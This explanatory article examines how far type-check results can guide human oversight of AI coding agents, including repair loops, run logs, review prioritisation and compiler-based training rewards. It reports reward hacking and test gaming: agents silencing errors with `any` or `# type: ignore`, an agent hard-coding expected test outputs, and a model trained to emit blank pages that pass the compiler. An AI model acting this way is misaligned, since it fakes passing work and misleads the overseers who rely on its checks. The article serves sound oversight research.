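| Correct before the check | After a pass, *d* = 0.15 | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 67% | 91% |
| 80% | 82% | 89% | 98% |
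| 95% | 96% | 97% | 99% |

For TypeScript, *d*, the share of incorrect programs that the check rejects, is probably near the low end. Gao and colleagues put it at 15% for human bugs, and type errors made up about 16% and 25% of the failed programs on Mündler and colleagues' two benchmarks. *d* can be higher in stricter languages. When GPT-5 wrote Haskell for Lang and colleagues, 42% of all its programs were correct, compared with 56% of those that compiled, which puts *d* at 0.42 if syntax errors are included. In Java it was only 0.12. Types that state a full specification can push *d* above 0.9, but passing the check then shows only that the code meets the specification, which may itself be wrong.

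Checkers also reject some correct programs, such as a list function by Gemma 2 9B that TypeScript rejected. If the checker rejects a share *f* of the correct programs, *p* becomes *p*(1 − *f*) in both places where it stands alone in the formula. A pass is evidence of correctness only when *d* is larger than *f*. In a partly typed project with many false alarms, *d* and *f* may be close.

### When the agent repairs until the checker is silent

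So far, each program has been checked only once, but an agent usually repeats the check until no errors remain. Every finished program then passes, so passing does not distinguish good programs from bad ones. Mehta found the same problem with agents' decisions to submit their work (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026). One model submitted an answer in every trial but solved only 44% of the tasks, so submission was no evidence of success.

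The repairs make some programs correct, which raises the overall share of correct programs by *t* × *r*, as before. Here *t*, the share of ill-typed programs, is now (1 − *p*) × *d*, and *r* is the chance that a repaired program is correct. The next table starts from 80% correct and sets *r* at one third, which is roughly the rate for Mündler and colleagues' programs that compiled after rewriting and far below the 97.9% for the planted errors in Shplait.

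| *d* | Passed first time | Correct, of those | Needed repair | Correct, of those | Correct, of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 97% | 82% | 3% | 33% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 89% | 10% | 33% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 82% | 98% | 18% | 33% | 86% |

An overseer who sees only the final result has only the figures in the last column. An overseer who also has the run's log can see which programs passed the first time and which were repaired. When *d* is 0.5, the repaired programs are a tenth of the total but contain 40% of the remaining wrong ones, so they are a good place to start reading. When *d* is 0.15, they contain only about a tenth of the wrong ones.

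The log has to include the edit that removed each error, because the agent may have silenced the error with an escape hatch such as `any` instead of fixing the code. Agents add `any` far more often than people do. An overseer has more reason to read the code after a silenced error than after a repaired one, because the checker found a possible fault that nobody has dealt with.

### Whether errors on the way predict failure

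The calculation assumes that a program that needed repair is less likely to be correct. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a broader version of this assumption on 147,002 agent runs. They counted events early in each run, such as error outputs, edits, test commands and files read, and used the counts to predict whether the agent would succeed.

The researchers scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen successful run above a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing scores 0.50. In the largest set of runs, a predictor that used only the issue description scored 0.57, and adding the events from the first 20,000 tokens raised this to 0.61. But when they compared successful and failed attempts at the same issue, the score was about 0.50. After 60,000 tokens it was still only 0.56, and by then more than three quarters of the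 runs had finished.

The early record therefore mostly reflects how hard the issue is. It can still help an overseer decide which finished work to read, since hard issues produce more faults, but it barely helps in choosing between two attempts at the same issue. It was also a poor reason to stop a run. In 216 of the 224 settings that Srinivasan and colleagues tried, letting the agent continue solved more issues at a lower average cost than restarting it.

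This is only indirect evidence about type errors. The counts included all kinds of error output, and only about a third of the runs in the largest set had edited any code within the first 20,000 tokens, so most could not yet have introduced a type error. A type checker's report on the first complete draft might be a better predictor.

A longer log isn't necessarily a bad sign. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 agents on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Every agent took more steps when it failed than when it succeeded, because harder issues take longer. On the same issue, though, the agents that succeeded took 10% more steps on average than those that failed. Agents that read more before their first edit and spent more of their steps on validation tended to solve more issues. An overseer who distrusted any run with many checker messages might therefore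 penalize agents for checking often.

The timing of errors may matter more than their number. In the 1,184 failed runs studied in *Failure as a Process* (2026), the decisive mistake typically came at step 7, and the first visible sign of failure appeared around step 16. A type check after every edit could shorten that delay, but only for mistakes that break a type rule.

*Opera* (2026) shows how a second model can use such messages while the agent is still working. TypeScript's compiler reported two errors in a helper function. The agent fixed one, then began searching another file although the compiler was still reporting the second error. A critic model following the run pointed this out, and the agent fixed the error in its next edit. The compiler still listed 31 errors in other files, so the critic also helped by picking out the one that belonged to the task.

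### Deciding which changes people read

Some researchers have built predictors to direct reviewers' attention, though mostly using information other than type checks. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, used the size of a change, the types of file it touched and similar features to predict which of 33,707 agent pull requests would need the most reviews and comments. The predictor's AUC was 0.96 on later pull requests and 0.83 on projects outside its training data. A team that read the 20% of pull requests with the highest predicted effort would have caught 69% of those that needed the most review.

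But low review effort doesn't mean the code is correct. A small change with a wrong formula may attract no comments, and the predictor would rate it as low-effort. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) also uses only what is known when the pull request opens, which leaves out the results of automatic checks. Neither study tests whether using a first draft's type errors would improve the selection.

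Agents can sort some type errors themselves. Pohle's *AgenticTyper* (2026), a tool for adding types to old JavaScript projects, instructs its agents to add a suppression comment when they cannot resolve an error without changing the program's behaviour. If the error points to a real bug, the comment marks it for a person to review. If the code is valid but the checker cannot verify it, the comment explains why. The tool also compares the compiled JavaScript before and after each edit, so that an agent cannot change the program's behaviour unnoticed.

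*CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes a similar division of labour for Java, in which one agent decides whether a warning is genuine and another fixes or suppresses it. Suppression can be the right response when a warning is false, and banning it outright would push agents into rewriting correct code. But its scope matters, because one of the two suppression methods silences a single rule, while the other, the comment `//NOSONAR`, silences every warning on the line, including any that a later edit introduces.

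### Types, tests, linters and human review

A linter is a program that looks for suspicious or untidy patterns in code, such as variables that nothing uses. Like a type checker, it does not run the program. The main differences between the four kinds of check are:

| Check | Cost and speed | Coverage | Faults it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type checker | Almost free once the code has types; usually seconds | Every possible run of the typed code | Wrong kinds of values, missing arguments, forgotten cases |
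| Tests | Someone has to write them; seconds to hours | Only the runs that the tests try | Wrong results, crashes, slow code |
| Linter | Almost free; usually seconds | All the code, but only for known patterns | Undefined names, unreachable code, poor style |
| Human review | Skilled time; minutes to days | Whatever the reviewer has time to read | Misunderstood requirements, poor design |

All four raise false alarms. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes tests in the original SWE-bench so specific that they could reject correct fixes. Linters produce large numbers of warnings, many of them false, and *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models are 69% to 81% accurate at deciding which ones matter. Human reviewers are inconsistent too. When METR asked maintainers to review old changes that their projects had already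 merged, the maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

That result comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a follow-up to its smaller 2025 study. In the earlier study, an agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects. About 38% of the attempts passed the maintainers' tests, but METR's staff then read 15 of the changes and found none ready to merge. The four that had passed the tests all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had problems with linting, formatting or typing, and one had a fault in its main function. Making these four usable would have taken an estimated 26 minutes each.

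In the newer study, four maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five models. They would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency. Some of these changes did not solve the problem, some broke other code, and some were poorly written. A type checker could catch some of the breakage but would help little with the other problems. The newest model was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and the agents had no chance to respond to feedback, so current agents may do considerably better.

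As in Luu's Pandoc runs, an agent can also write code that fits only the tests. In an extreme case from *SpecBench* (2026), an agent asked to build a C compiler stored the expected outputs for the public tests in a 2,900-line table. The program passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. A type checker would not have caught this, because the table and a real compiler have the same type: both take text and return text. *SpecBench* found that such deliberate exploits were rare, and that programs more often failed because their features did not work together.

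Since most teams already have tests, the useful quantity is how much a type check adds to them. Suppose again that 800 of 1,000 programs are correct, that tests reject 70% of the wrong ones, and that a type checker would reject 15%. The tests alone leave 60 wrong programs. What the checker adds depends on the overlap:

| Faults that the type checker finds | Wrong programs left | Correct, of those that pass both |
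|---|---|---|
| The tests find all of them too | 60 | 93% |
| The tests find 70% of them | 51 | 94% |
| The tests find none of them | 30 | 96% |

A checker that raises an overseer's confidence by two points when used alone could therefore catch half of the faults that the tests miss, or none of them. The checker helps most when the tests run little of the code.

### The type check as a training reward

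Developers can also use a checker's verdict to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For code, the score usually comes from tests, but on hard problems nearly every attempt may fail and score zero, which leaves the model little to learn from. A compiler can still distinguish between two failed attempts, because one may contain fewer errors.

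*Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (2025) proposes a reward for each step an agent takes. If *D* is the number of errors the tools report, the main part of the reward is:

reward = *w* × (*D* before the step − *D* after the step)

The weight *w* sets how much an error counts. Over a whole run, these rewards add up to *w* times the difference between the first and last error counts, so an agent gains nothing by creating an error and then removing it. The proposal adds these rewards to the one for completing the task.

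Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, measured what a reward without tests can achieve. They trained DiffuCoder, a model that refines a whole program in several passes instead of writing it token by token. One version learned from test results, another from the score of Pylint, a linter for Python, and others from simpler checks. These are the percentages of problems each version then solved in three out of three attempts:

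| Source of the reward | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 |
| Code in the expected format | 65.2 | 57.7 | 14.0 |
| Valid syntax | 52.0 | 58.3 | 7.3 |
| Pylint score | 67.1 | 61.7 | 15.5 |

Using Pylint's score as the reward gave the best result on all three benchmarks, and each training attempt took 9.4% less time because no tests had to run. But most of the large gain on HumanEval also appeared when the reward required only that software could find the code in the model's answer. So the gain may come more from how badly the test reward worked than from what Pylint found. Rewarding valid syntax roughly halved the score on LiveCodeBench, the hardest benchmark. With a second model, Pylint's benefits were smaller and varied by benchmark. Pylint also isn't a type checker, and much of its score concerns style.

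A model trained only to pass compiler checks can learn to write code that compiles but doesn't work. In *BoT-GRPO*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model at Amazon to write web applications. When the reward came only from a compiler and a linter, the share of applications that compiled rose to about 74%, but they displayed a blank page. The model had learned to write a header and a few input fields, followed by repeated or placeholder text, which was enough to pass both checks. The researchers solved the problem by adding a language model that read the code and judged whether it did what the user had asked.

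Compiler messages did help as part of that richer reward. Because they give line numbers, Yang, Xiao and colleagues could lower the score of the code around each reported error instead of giving the whole program the same score. With this and similar penalties from the linter and the judging model, the compile rate reached 80% up to 1.9 times as fast. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) likewise recommends basing the reward on running the code wherever tests or another reliable check exist.

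Escape hatches such as `# type: ignore` are the type-checking equivalent of the blank page. Adding one lowers *D* by as much as a correct repair does, and it is shorter and never fails. In a gradually typed language, deleting an annotation can have the same effect. A model trained to reduce *D* would therefore tend to learn these shortcuts unless the reward counted each new escape hatch as an error and the developers prevented the model from changing the checker's settings or the required types. The blank pages show that models find such shortcuts in practice, but they don't measure how often training teaches a model to silence type errors.

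An overseer cannot assume that a clean type check is equally trustworthy from every model, because models differ greatly in how readily they cheat. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The share was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The highest among the 20 models was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The scenarios are not specifically about type errors.

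### A cheap signal or false comfort

The strongest case for type errors as a signal is that they take almost no compute, arrive within seconds and cover code that no test runs. They can also stop a mistake before it does damage. *LACUNA* (2026) gives an example in which an agent has to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new balance. Its code subtracts the 50 but returns a sentence instead of a number. The system checks all the code before running any of it and rejects it, so the balance stays at 100. Without the check, the program would have changed the balance before anyone noticed the error.

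Supporters can add that *d* depends partly on which types a program uses. *Position* (2025) describes a helper program that suggests stricter types while an agent works. If a to-do application stores each action as plain text, the compiler accepts a misspelled one. The helper suggests a type that allows only "ADD_TODO", "REMOVE_TODO" and "TOGGLE_TODO". The compiler then reports the misspelling, and can also report any part of the program that fails to handle one of the three actions. Each such type lets the checker reject more of the agent's later mistakes without anyone having to read more code.

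The opposing argument concerns the faults that remain after code passes a type check. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 issues that needed only a small fix but none of the 19 agents had solved. The best agents found the right file every time, and their fixes compiled and passed the agents' own tests. In one issue, the drawing library Matplotlib doubled an image's resolution each time a program saved and reloaded it. The agent edited four files that deal with displays, when the correct fix was three lines in the code that saves the image. A resolution of 400 has the same type as one of 200, so an ordinary type checker would have accepted the wrong fix.

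A clean report could even lead to more wrong programs passing review if it makes reviewers less careful. In the earlier example with *d* at 0.15, repairs reduce the number of wrong programs from 200 to 190. A reviewer who catches half of all wrong programs would let 100 through without the checker and 95 with it. But if the clean report leads the same reviewer to read less carefully and catch fewer than 47%, more than 100 get through, which is worse than having no checker. With *d* at 0.9, repairs leave 140 wrong programs, and the reviewer's catch rate could fall to 29% before the benefit disappeared.

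Both sides can accept this arithmetic but disagree about how many of the faults that escape a team's tests are type errors, how often its agents silence an error instead of fixing it, and how much less carefully people read code that has passed the type check. A team can estimate the first two by saving the checker's report on each first draft, along with the edits that removed the errors, and comparing these records with the bugs found later.

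The effect on reviewers is harder to measure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, who wanted more than passing automatic checks before they spent time on an AI-written change. They also wanted a limited scope, a reason for the change that made sense for the project, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for the code after the merge. These are people's own accounts of how they review. Testing whether a clean report makes them less careful would require giving reviewers the same faulty code with and without the report and counting the faults they find.
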